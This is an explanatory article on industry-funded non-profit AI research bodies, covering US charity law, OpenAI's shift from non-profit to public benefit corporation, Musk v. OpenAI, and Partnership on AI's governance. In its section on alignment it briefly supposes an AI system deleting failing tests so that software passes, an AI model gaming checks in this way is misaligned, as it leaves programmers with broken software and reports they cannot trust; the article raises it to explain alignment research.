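# Industry-backed non-profit research on the future of advanced AI

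## What counts as an industry-backed non-profit research initiative?

In June 2026, former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched Raise US, a non-profit that aims to help American workers adapt as artificial intelligence (AI) changes their jobs. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation as anchor partners of Raise US, so companies that build and sell AI are helping to pay for work on how AI affects employment.

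An industry-backed initiative is a research body or fund that gets a substantial part of its money, computing power or founding support from AI companies, or from their founders and investors. Such initiatives have multiplied since 2015, when OpenAI, now the maker of ChatGPT, began as a non-profit laboratory. The definition includes computing power because experiments on large AI models need a great deal of it, and universities often struggle to afford enough. According to the Observer, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Lori had given universities and non-profits computing capacity worth $108.3 million by mid-May 2026.

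Who funds a body and who decides what it studies are better guides to its classification than its name or mission statement. A company can fund a whole programme but let outside scientists pick the projects, or it can give little money but hold a seat on the committee that rejects topics. There is also no agreed cut-off for "substantial" funding, so classifying a body with forty donors, three of them AI companies, is a judgement call. In such cases, knowing who sets the research questions usually helps more than arguing over percentages.

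### The subject of the research

Advanced AI means systems more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though organisations define it differently, so two bodies that claim to study AGI may mean quite different systems. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models.

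Much of the research concerns alignment, or making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, a system told to make a piece of software pass its tests might delete the tests that fail, which satisfies the instruction but doesn't fix the software as the programmer intended. Alignment researchers look for ways to prevent this, including in systems too capable for people to check their work line by line. Other organizations study the effects of AI on jobs, security or government.

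A research agenda is the written list of questions that an organization will study or pay others to study. Influence over the agenda is hard to detect from outside because readers can examine a published paper's methods and data but not the proposals that nobody funded.

### Legal forms, control and disclosure

Many of these bodies are American, and US tax law classifies them. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code must serve the public and may not distribute profit. Each such charity is either a public charity or a private foundation. Under the Internal Revenue Service's *EO operational requirements*, it is a private foundation unless it requests public charity status and qualifies for it.

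A public charity usually raises money from many sources, which may include corporations. Its board has legal control. Giving money doesn't entitle donors to direct the board, but tax law does little to keep them off it. According to the IRS's *Governance and Related Topics*, the law generally prescribes no particular management structure. State law and the charity's bylaws determine who picks the directors. The IRS requires the charity to report how many voting members of its board are independent on Form 990, an annual return that anyone may read.

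The public learns much less about donors. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a charity must normally give the IRS the name of everyone who contributed $5,000 or more in a year, but it may withhold those names from the public and show only the amounts. A charity that draws at least a third of its support from the public can list fewer donors. If it took in $700,000, it must list only those who gave more than $14,000, or 2% of the total. However, donor names on the original application for tax exemption are open to inspection, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, so founding backers may be visible where later ones are not.

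Private foundations typically get most of their money from a single source, often one family or one corporation, and most of them make grants instead of running programmes, as the IRS's *Life cycle of a public charity/private foundation* explains. A family or small group typically controls the board. Because foundations are less open to public scrutiny, the law imposes extra operating restrictions and excise taxes on them and requires them to disclose their contributors. So a foundation set up by one AI founder has to name its donor, while a public charity funded jointly by several AI companies does not.

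The Huangs' family foundation discloses only the first recipient of its grants. It reported $126 million in grants for 2024, and about $82 million of that went to Schwab Charitable, a donor-advised fund. Such a fund receives a donor's gift and later passes it on, usually on the donor's advice. Schwab Charitable's public filings do not show where the Huangs' money ends up, according to the Observer.

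A 501(c)(6) association, which the IRS calls a business league, works for its members. The IRS requires it to improve conditions in a whole line of business rather than perform services for particular firms, and it may lobby for that purpose. The member companies usually choose the board. This kind of association has to tell the public the least about its contributors. It no longer has to report their names even to the IRS, though it must keep them on file and produce them on request. The Frontier Model Forum, through which frontier developers cooperate on safety, has this form.

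Some projects are not separate legal entities. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity extends its tax-exempt status to a project, most commonly by making it an internal programme. Business Law Today, a magazine for business lawyers, explains that the sponsor's board then has legal control, the money raised for the project belongs to the sponsor, and the founder typically runs the project day to day only because the board has delegated that job. The sponsor often keeps 5 to 15% of the money as a fee. The project files no tax return of its own, so outsiders have to look for it in the sponsor's accounts. Careful founders negotiate a clause that lets the project move to another charity later.

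In another version, the pre-approved grant, the project is a separate person or organisation that controls its own work, while the sponsor has the final say over the money. *Fiscal Sponsorship: 6 Ways To Do It Right*, a handbook summarised in *THE MODELS*, also describes much looser arrangements, down to one in which the project has its own charitable status and the sponsor only helps with the bookkeeping. Finding out who controls a fiscally sponsored project therefore requires reading its contract.

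Governments also run funds that accept company money, such as the Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The officials in charge answer to ministers rather than a charity's board, and a contributing company has only the influence that its agreement with the government allows. These funds are reported in public accounts rather than American charity filings, and freedom-of-information law covers them, usually with exemptions for commercial secrets.

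An in-house institute is a research unit that belongs to a company, even if it publishes outside authors. The company's directors control it, and the company decides how much to reveal about its budget and unpublished work. It is not a non-profit, but it belongs in the comparison because such units publish on the same questions, and the word "institute" could easily lead readers to mistake them for independent organisations.

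### What "non-profit" guarantees

A non-profit may earn more than it spends, but the law restricts what happens to the surplus. The IRS bars a 501(c)(3) charity from operating for the benefit of private interests, such as its creator or the creator's family, and no part of its net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. Business leagues face the same ban on paying out earnings. Grants and reasonable salaries are lawful.

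Charities that do scientific research must do it in the public interest. A 1971 IRS ruling says this requires making the results available to the public without discrimination. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) applies this requirement to company-sponsored research, which qualifies if the results, with all relevant information, are published promptly. If the results are withheld, or delayed well beyond the time reasonably needed to establish ownership rights, the work counts as a business unrelated to the charity's purpose. This gives a sponsor some reason not to bury an unwelcome finding, but the ruling only changes the work's tax classification and doesn't prohibit withholding results.

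None of this governs who chooses the research questions. Another IRS ruling, from 1969, describes an industry association that paid universities for specific research projects. The association published the results and licensed any patents royalty-free to all applicants who met its quality standards, but a committee of technical experts from its own membership chose the projects.

A donor can still decline to renew a non-profit's grant, and a director who expects that may avoid an awkward topic without being asked. Non-profit status therefore gives good assurance that nobody is drawing dividends from the research, but very little that the research is independent of its donors. That independence depends on who sits on the board, how long the money lasts and who can veto a project.

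### Eight bodies compared

The table applies both questions to eight bodies. The last column names the person or group with formal authority to approve or refuse an agenda. Staff write most agendas, and a board that always approves them has less influence in practice than the table implies. The board of the Partnership on AI, a forum for companies, academics and civil-society groups, includes people from Brown University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

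| Body | Legal form | Source of money | Final decision on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 501(c)(3) charity | Chiefly its stake in OpenAI's business | Its own board |
| Partnership on AI | 501(c)(3) charity | Companies and philanthropic foundations | A board that mixes companies with outsiders |
| Frontier Model Forum | 501(c)(6) association | Member companies | A board of member companies |
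| AI Safety Fund | Grant fund inside another body | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors | Frontier Model Forum, which has managed it directly since 2025 |
| Alignment Project | Government-run fund | Government, companies and philanthropic donors | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| DeepMind Institute | In-house institute | Google DeepMind | The company |
| Good Ventures | Private foundation | The Moskovitz and Tuna fortune | The foundation, on the advice of the grant researchers at Coefficient Giving |
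| Raise US | Non-profit organisation | Companies and philanthropic donors | Its own board; employers help to design the pilots |

The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project both pay outside researchers and have a similar mix of donors. Readers could not tell from a list of sponsors that an association of AI companies manages the fund and a government institute runs the project.

### Raise US and the edge of research

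Raise US discloses its backers but not how much each has promised, so it is only partly clear who pays for it. At its launch it sought $1 billion in multi-year commitments and had secured over half. The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job*, citing the *New York Times*, puts the amount secured at $500 million. By 29 October 2026 commitments had passed $735 million, with Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart among the new backers, according to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026). The Decoder describes Raise US as largely bankrolled by the companies that cause the disruption. That may be right, but the backers also include General Motors, UPS, Eli Lilly and several family foundations, and outsiders can't check what share comes from which companies without the individual sums.

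Formally, the AI companies have little control over Raise US's decisions. The board members Raise US announced at its launch are Raimondo, Holcomb and four people from philanthropy and non-profits. One of the four, Julie Mikuta, comes from a donor, Charles and Lynn Schusterman Family Philanthropies. No employee of the four anchor partners is on the board or the larger advisory board. The advisory board includes economists, the president of the AFL-CIO (the American trade union federation) and executives from other donors such as Bank of America and Blackstone.

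Much of the organisation's work is providing services rather than doing research, because it does not begin with an open question. In Arkansas, it supports a career-guidance platform that uses AI to connect students and jobseekers with training and employers. In Maryland, it is helping to expand service-year placements in healthcare and education. It is also building a national platform for apprenticeships.

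The trials that Raise US is planning with academic researchers come closer. One idea is wage insurance, which temporarily makes up part of the income that a worker loses by moving to a lower-paid job. Another is short-time compensation, which, as the Financial Express explains, helps companies to cut hours instead of laying people off. A pilot of either policy counts as research if it is designed so that it could show the policy doesn't work. That requires a comparison group, an outcome fixed in advance and publication whatever the result. Raise US has chosen its outcome, which is whether workers get and keep good jobs. A high placement rate alone would be weak evidence that a policy worked, since some of those workers would have found jobs anyway.

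The Policy Lab is the part of Raise US that most clearly belongs with the other research bodies. It studies what works and turns the findings into recommendations for governments and employers. Raise US has promised that no corporate contributions will fund the Lab's work. This promise is valuable, but industry could still influence the Lab in two ways. First, the OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit, so its money may not count as corporate. Second, the companies in the employer coalition, including AI developers, co-design the pilots, so they have a say in which policies are tested and therefore in what evidence the Lab can use.

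## What happened to OpenAI's original non-profit plan?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory whose founders wanted it to do AI research without having to earn money. It is now one of the world's most valuable companies, and a charity called the OpenAI Foundation legally controls it. The plan changed mainly in 2019 and 2025, and both times OpenAI said it needed to raise more capital.

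### The launch

Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, listed OpenAI's backers, who included Tesla and SpaceX CEO Elon Musk, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, investor Peter Thiel, and Sam Altman and Jessica Livingston of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Amazon's cloud-computing arm and the IT company Infosys also joined. Together they pledged $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the following few years.

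OpenAI has since said that the non-profit received about $130 million in total donations, or 13% of the sum announced. Musk gave $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), which is more than a quarter of that total.

The founders made OpenAI a non-profit because they worried about who was steering AI research. Much of it took place inside Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu, or at universities with close ties to such companies. OpenAI promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

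OpenAI made similar promises to the IRS when it applied for tax exemption in 2016. TRT World's *Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance* recounts that, in the application, OpenAI said it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit organisations or for any role in developing commercial products. OpenAI also said it would make its research freely available on a nondiscriminatory basis, wording close to the IRS's test for scientific charities. These were statements of intent, and a charity may change its plans if it reports the change on its annual returns. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises non-profits, said OpenAI had reported its changes.

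OpenAI was independent of any company's product plans, but the people who paid for it also governed it. Musk and Altman were co-chairs, and Altman, who had lent the non-profit $10 million, was one of its four founding directors. Ilya Sutskever, a former Google researcher, directed the research, and Greg Brockman, who came from the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The first agenda included an AI agent that could solve a wide variety of games, a robot that could do housework and a system that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language. Higginbotham welcomed the new laboratory but objected that nobody from outside the technology industry was taking part.

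### The Charter and the cost of computing

Musk left the board in February 2018. Two months later OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing AGI. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to using any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also stated that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, and company directors normally owe it to the company and its shareholders.

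OpenAI's most unusual commitment was to stop competing with a rival project and start helping it if the rival shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The Charter suggests a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years as a typical trigger. However, OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival qualified, and the Charter names no outsider who could enforce the promise.

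In the Charter, OpenAI also qualified its 2015 promises. It now expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and to need substantial resources.

By then its leaders had decided that donations could not pay for the computing power. In May 2018 OpenAI published an estimate that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year, so unless chips became much cheaper, the largest experiment would cost about ten times as much each year. OpenAI's leaders later wrote that they had realised in 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. At that rate, even the full $1 billion pledge would have lasted less than a year.

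Hiring was a related problem. A 501(c)(3) charity may not distribute profit, so it can't offer researchers shares, and OpenAI was competing for staff with companies that could.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff and work into it. Investors and employees could make money from the company, but only up to a cap. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had invested, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Everything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

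The non-profit's board controlled OpenAI LP through a management company that the non-profit owned. Investors were limited partners, with a claim on profits but no say in how the company was run. They had to sign an agreement that OpenAI's obligation to the Charter came before their returns. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion on these terms in July 2019 and did not get a seat on the board.

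This arrangement gave the board strong formal authority. A director of an ordinary company who turned down a profitable product for the good of humanity could face angry shareholders, but OpenAI's directors had no shareholders to answer to. However, the company now needed Microsoft's money and computers, and its employees held stakes whose value depended on commercial success, so the people under the board's authority had good reasons to resist its orders.

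### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of the non-profit's board, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been consistently candid with the board and gave the public no further details. Brockman lost his position as chair and resigned from the company.

The dismissal was legally sound, and it lasted five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the decision. If they had all left, the board would have controlled a company with almost no employees. The board agreed to Altman's return, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair.

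People usually conclude that a non-profit board has little real power once the organisation depends on investors and staff who want it to grow, and that seems mostly right. When the board acted, employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, so many of them stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed.

But the episode isn't a clean test, because the board also handled it badly. It had not prepared Microsoft or the staff, and it never publicly explained its reasons in a way that might have won them over. The law firm WilmerHale, which later investigated for the new board, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. A board that could show evidence of a specific danger might have kept more of the staff on its side.

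### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a more conventional company, in which the non-profit would be a wealthy shareholder but no longer have control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could object, because state attorneys general protect charities' assets. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the non-profit's control.

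The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion and said the foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. The stake was about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's. Shareholders now own ordinary equity, with no limit on their returns.

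Whether the foundation got a good price for giving up the caps depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Under the 2019 terms, the non-profit would be paid last but would receive everything above the caps. Under the new terms, it shares in the company's value from the start. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps totaled $300 billion and the non-profit got nothing until the company had paid out that much. If OpenAI paid out $350 billion over its lifetime, the non-profit would receive $50 billion under the old terms and $91 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $1 trillion, the non-profit would receive $700 billion under the old terms and $260 billion under the new ones. The two deals would be equal at a total payout of about $405 billion.

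Although the extra shares reduce the charity's loss in the most lucrative outcomes, the new terms are still better for it if OpenAI is a moderate success and worse if AGI is as lucrative as OpenAI's founders expected, which is the case the caps were meant for.

The foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of its stake. It has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. The Delaware attorney general's statement of no objection set further conditions:

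- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the foundation's board, can require safety measures up to halting the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may observe the company's board but may not be a member of it.
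- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must not also be directors of the company.
- The attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The committee's power to stop a release is more useful than the power the board used in 2023, because the committee can stop a single product without the directors having to remove a popular chief executive. A public official also backs this power and can ask why the committee did or did not act.

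The main weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members, and Taylor chairs both, so the foundation's directors are largely supervising themselves when they oversee the company.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He can observe the company's board but not vote on it, so he appears to be the second separate director that Delaware required, appointed seven weeks before the deadline. He is well qualified to question the company's safety claims. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he must recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

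The foundation's wealth creates a second conflict. Its stake grows as the company succeeds, which Taylor presents as an advantage. It also means that delaying a major model could lower the value of the shares that pay for the foundation's grants. At the end of 2025, a 10% fall would have cost the foundation about $14 billion, more than half of the $25 billion it has promised to spend. Even a director who cares only about the mission could hesitate to approve a delay, since that money might do a lot of good.

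### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, arguing that Altman and others, in order to make money, had betrayed the charity he helped to fund. According to Ruwitch (2026), the suit could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the non-profit up to $150 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to dismantle the for-profit company.

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May a nine-person jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as saying she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot".

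The verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promises. The verdict form, described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), shows that the jury answered only questions about the time limit. Musk announced an appeal the next day. It will be difficult to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, such as when he learned of the alleged harm. Unless he succeeds, the restructuring stands and no court will have ruled on his main complaint.

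Musk was an awkward defender of the charity. He has run a competing AI company, xAI, since 2023, and OpenAI's lawyers argued that he was trying to slow down a rival, as The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. Musk denied it. His motive doesn't affect whether the charity was wronged, but his role in defending it shows a gap in how the law protects charities. The public usually can't sue over a charity's mission, so enforcement falls to attorneys general, who had already negotiated their own settlement with OpenAI, and to the occasional insider with their own claim.

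### What the non-profit has spent

The non-profit's own activity nearly stopped after 2019. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* cites tax filings that list expenses of $51 million in 2018 and $3.3 million in 2019. In 2024 the non-profit received $4,433 in contributions and gave away $7.6 million. Its grants that year included $1 million for the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

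The 94% drop in 2019 reflects the researchers' move to the for-profit company, which the non-profit controlled, rather than an equivalent fall in research. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specialises in non-profits, warned that the tax forms are a poor measure of how far OpenAI's work serves its charitable purpose. The forms do show that almost none of that work still took place inside the charity.

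As part of the restructuring, the foundation committed to spend $25 billion on health and on "AI resilience", OpenAI's term for work that helps society cope with the risks of AI. It set no deadline. In March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. This includes early spending towards the $25 billion, so the two sums overlap.

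The table lists the larger announcements. The amounts are promises rather than payments.

| Programme | Amount | Recipients | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 community organisations | Open call |
| The same fund, second wave | $9.5 million | Organisations using AI in health and other areas | Recommendations from the foundation's board |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | 163 non-profits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. | Applications from June 2026 |
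| Life sciences | $100 million at first | Work on Alzheimer's and other diseases | Programme led by Jacob Trefethen |
| AI resilience | Over $130 million at first | Organisations that the foundation had yet to name | Programme led by Wojciech Zaremba |
| Jobs and economic futures | $250 million | Research and practical work on AI and employment | Separate foundation programme |
| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million between them | City partners | Global open call |

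The community grants have the clearest process. Organisations apply through an open call, except that the board made the recommendations for the second wave of the first fund, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* (2025). Recipients can spend the money as they see fit. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says that they are free to choose any AI tool or none, which matters because the foundation could otherwise be buying customers for its own company. The joint programme with the Rockefeller Foundation asks cities to use frontier AI in public services, so it could bring business to OpenAI and its competitors.

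However, most of these community groups do not do research. AI resilience is the programme that bears most directly on advanced AI. Zaremba, who leads it, co-founded OpenAI and worked at the company until March 2026. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he sets out four areas to fund first: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the foundation now regards alignment as one part of a larger problem.

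Zaremba also wants the foundation to support independent institutions that evaluate whether models are safe. Some of them would presumably test OpenAI's models. The foundation would then be paying evaluators of a company in which it holds almost all its wealth, through a programme run by one of that company's founders. This could still produce good research, and few other donors have as much to spend. But the grants would need stronger safeguards than a promise of independence, such as outside reviewers and funding that lasts long enough for a grantee to publish unfavourable results. OpenAI also makes some safety grants itself, including $7.5 million for the Alignment Project.

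Much less is known about how much money the foundation has paid out. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, says that by early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. If so, it has met its March target for commitments early. The tax filing described in the same report covers only 2025, so these figures probably come from the foundation itself and haven't been checked by anyone outside it. The programmes in the table account for a little over half of the $1 billion. Smaller projects, such as one on forecasting for small farmers, presumably make up some of the rest.

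That filing does give a reliable picture of the foundation's wealth. The non-profit had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year, its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, says this makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

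Its grants for 2025 were about $41 million, or 0.02% of that sum. The comparison is a little unfair, since the foundation received the stake only in October and can't easily sell shares in a company that isn't publicly traded. But even $1 billion a year would be 0.6%. US private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which for a fund this size would be more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, so it isn't required to spend at that rate.

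### Was the mission abandoned?

Critics can point to many broken promises. OpenAI told the IRS that it did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures, and it has done both. It promised to make its research freely available but now keeps the details of its best models secret. It told investors that their returns would be capped, then removed the cap. In the critics' view, donations and tax breaks funded the early work, and private shareholders will collect most of the profit.

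OpenAI says its mission was always to make AGI benefit everyone, and that the non-profit laboratory was only a means to that end. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, said the goals have stayed the same while the way of pursuing them has evolved. OpenAI also regards its products as part of the mission, because they help people solve problems and many are free.

OpenAI's costs support its claim that it needed investors to build the most capable models itself. The company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, according to leaked accounts described by Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. At that rate, all the donations the non-profit ever received would have lasted about two and a half days, and the full $1 billion pledge would have lasted 19 days. No charity has ever raised money on that scale from donors.

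It doesn't follow that OpenAI had to build them. A laboratory with $51 million a year could have studied alignment, tested other companies' systems and published everything. The objection is that it would have had little influence over how AGI was built, and the Charter says that OpenAI must be at the frontier of AI capabilities to be effective. That argument is reasonable, but it is a judgement about strategy, and the people who made it went on to run a very valuable company.

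The funding argument is also weaker for 2025 than for 2019. By 2025 OpenAI had raised billions from investors who accepted the caps and the non-profit's control. It said that it could raise the much larger sums it now needed only by offering ordinary shares. That may be true, since it raised $122 billion in March 2026, five months after the caps were removed. But nobody can say how much it would have raised if it had loosened the caps instead. OpenAI had also said that investors needed the non-profit's control to end, yet they invested after the attorneys general insisted on keeping it.

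The original plan, for research with no need to make money, ended in 2019 because of the cost of computing. It is harder to judge whether the foundation still takes the mission seriously. It has the legal power to put the mission ahead of profit, and far more money than the founders ever asked for. The strongest evidence would be if its board made a decision that cost the company a great deal, against the wishes of the company's management. The board tried this once, in 2023, and had to reverse its decision within a week.

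## How do competing companies govern a research body they share?

The OpenAI Foundation oversees a single company, but when several competing companies pay for a research body, none of them can control it alone. They have to decide together what it will study, and competition law limits what they may agree on. At Partnership on AI, companies share the board with non-profit organisations, while at the Frontier Model Forum only companies that build or deploy the most capable models have a vote.

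### Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined its board the following January. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profits, according to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. The first full board had six of each. Google and DeepMind, which Google owned, took turns filling one seat.

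It isn't always obvious whether a director holds a company seat or a non-profit one. Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017) lists Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, among the six people who joined the board alongside Apple's representative. OpenAI was still a pure non-profit, so it apparently first held a non-profit seat.

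About five years after its founding, the Partnership changed its bylaws to open the company seats to businesses other than the founders. Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* also announced a plan to expand the board to 18 within three years. Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), its tax return for 2024, lists 18 unpaid directors, nearly all of whom put in about an hour a week. Going by their published affiliations, nine worked for companies (Amazon, Apple, Capital One, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and, if it now counts as a company, OpenAI). The other nine came from universities, foundations, other non-profits and the BBC.

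The companies on Partnership on AI's board can't outvote the non-profits on their own. The board approves the overall research strategy and admits new members, but directors don't decide the content or findings of individual projects. Partnership on AI says this is meant to stop directors from controlling findings, even ones that could hurt the founding companies' profits.

The Partnership also restricts how companies give. Each member company makes an annual charitable contribution, and the main corporate funding goes towards general running costs, so a company can't use it to favour one programme over another. Companies supplied 53% of revenue in 2025 and philanthropies the other 47%, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual report 2025* (2026). Philanthropic donors have also sat on the board. Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation was its founding vice-chair, and the foundation's *Partnership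 on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* records a $750,000 grant in 2025, after he had left.

A company can still stop paying altogether. The Partnership took in $9.0 million in 2024 and spent $8.4 million, about 70% of it on its 28 employees. In 2023, it spent $1.5 million more than it received. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* shows net assets of $7.2 million at the end of 2024, enough to cover about ten months of spending if donors haven't reserved any of it for particular uses. The Partnership could survive on that while replacing one large donor, but probably not if most of the companies left together.

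The Partnership's first plan, in May 2017, grouped its work under seven themes, including safety, transparency and the economic effects of AI. The plan also included working groups to develop best practices, according to Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course*. The Partnership now has five programme areas. The board approves the strategy, and staff develop projects within it, often with a committee from the member organisations. For example, an executive of the software company Salesforce takes part in a steering committee on how businesses use AI.

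### From a working group to guidance on foundation models

The Partnership's best-known work on advanced AI concerns foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In April 2023 its safety programme began working with member organisations on shared practices for releasing these models. It published draft guidance for public comment that October, about a week before the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit.

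A developer selects how capable its model is and how it plans to release it, and the guidance lists recommended practices for that combination. It recommends less for a narrow research model than for a very capable general-purpose model released commercially. For the most capable models, the Partnership recommended releasing in stages and restricting access at first, because nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it.

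That advice was least convenient for companies that let anyone download their models, and Meta was the most prominent of them. Partnership on AI's *Annual report 2023* (2024) shows that Meta's Joelle Pineau was a vice-chair of the Partnership's board at the time. The Partnership gave the advice anyway, which is some evidence that the rule against directors dictating findings works. But it isn't a hard test, since the guidance was voluntary and Meta could ignore it.

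Partnership on AI continued this work with a 2025 report on how companies document the effects of their models after release. The Partnership notes that NIST, the US standards agency, cited the report. The citation is modest evidence of influence on officials, but doesn't show that any developer changed how it releases models.

### Access Now's resignation

Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, joined Partnership on AI in 2019 and resigned in October 2020. It had been sceptical of voluntary measures from the start, writing in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step and that governments also needed to enforce existing safeguards and create new binding ones.

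In its resignation letter, Access Now said that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had not found that the Partnership changed companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also complained that members' views were too far apart to produce anything useful for its own work. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that makes mass surveillance possible, and it had concluded that the Partnership would never support one. It did say it had learned from the discussions.

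Facial recognition divided the Partnership's members. Amazon and Microsoft, both members, were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while fellow members the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had led or supported campaigns to ban it. The Partnership published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*.

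Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing industry practice takes time and that a young organisation with two years of programme work had only laid the foundations. She said some companies had already made incremental changes, and her examples included Facebook and Microsoft joining a deepfake-detection competition that the Partnership oversaw. She also said the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but she wouldn't name them, so outsiders couldn't check the claim. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most effect.

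Her answer is plausible, but the Partnership had opposed a technology before, when it came out against algorithms that predict whether a defendant awaiting trial will reoffend or fail to appear in court. That position cost its founding companies little, whereas a ban on facial recognition would have cost Amazon and Microsoft sales.

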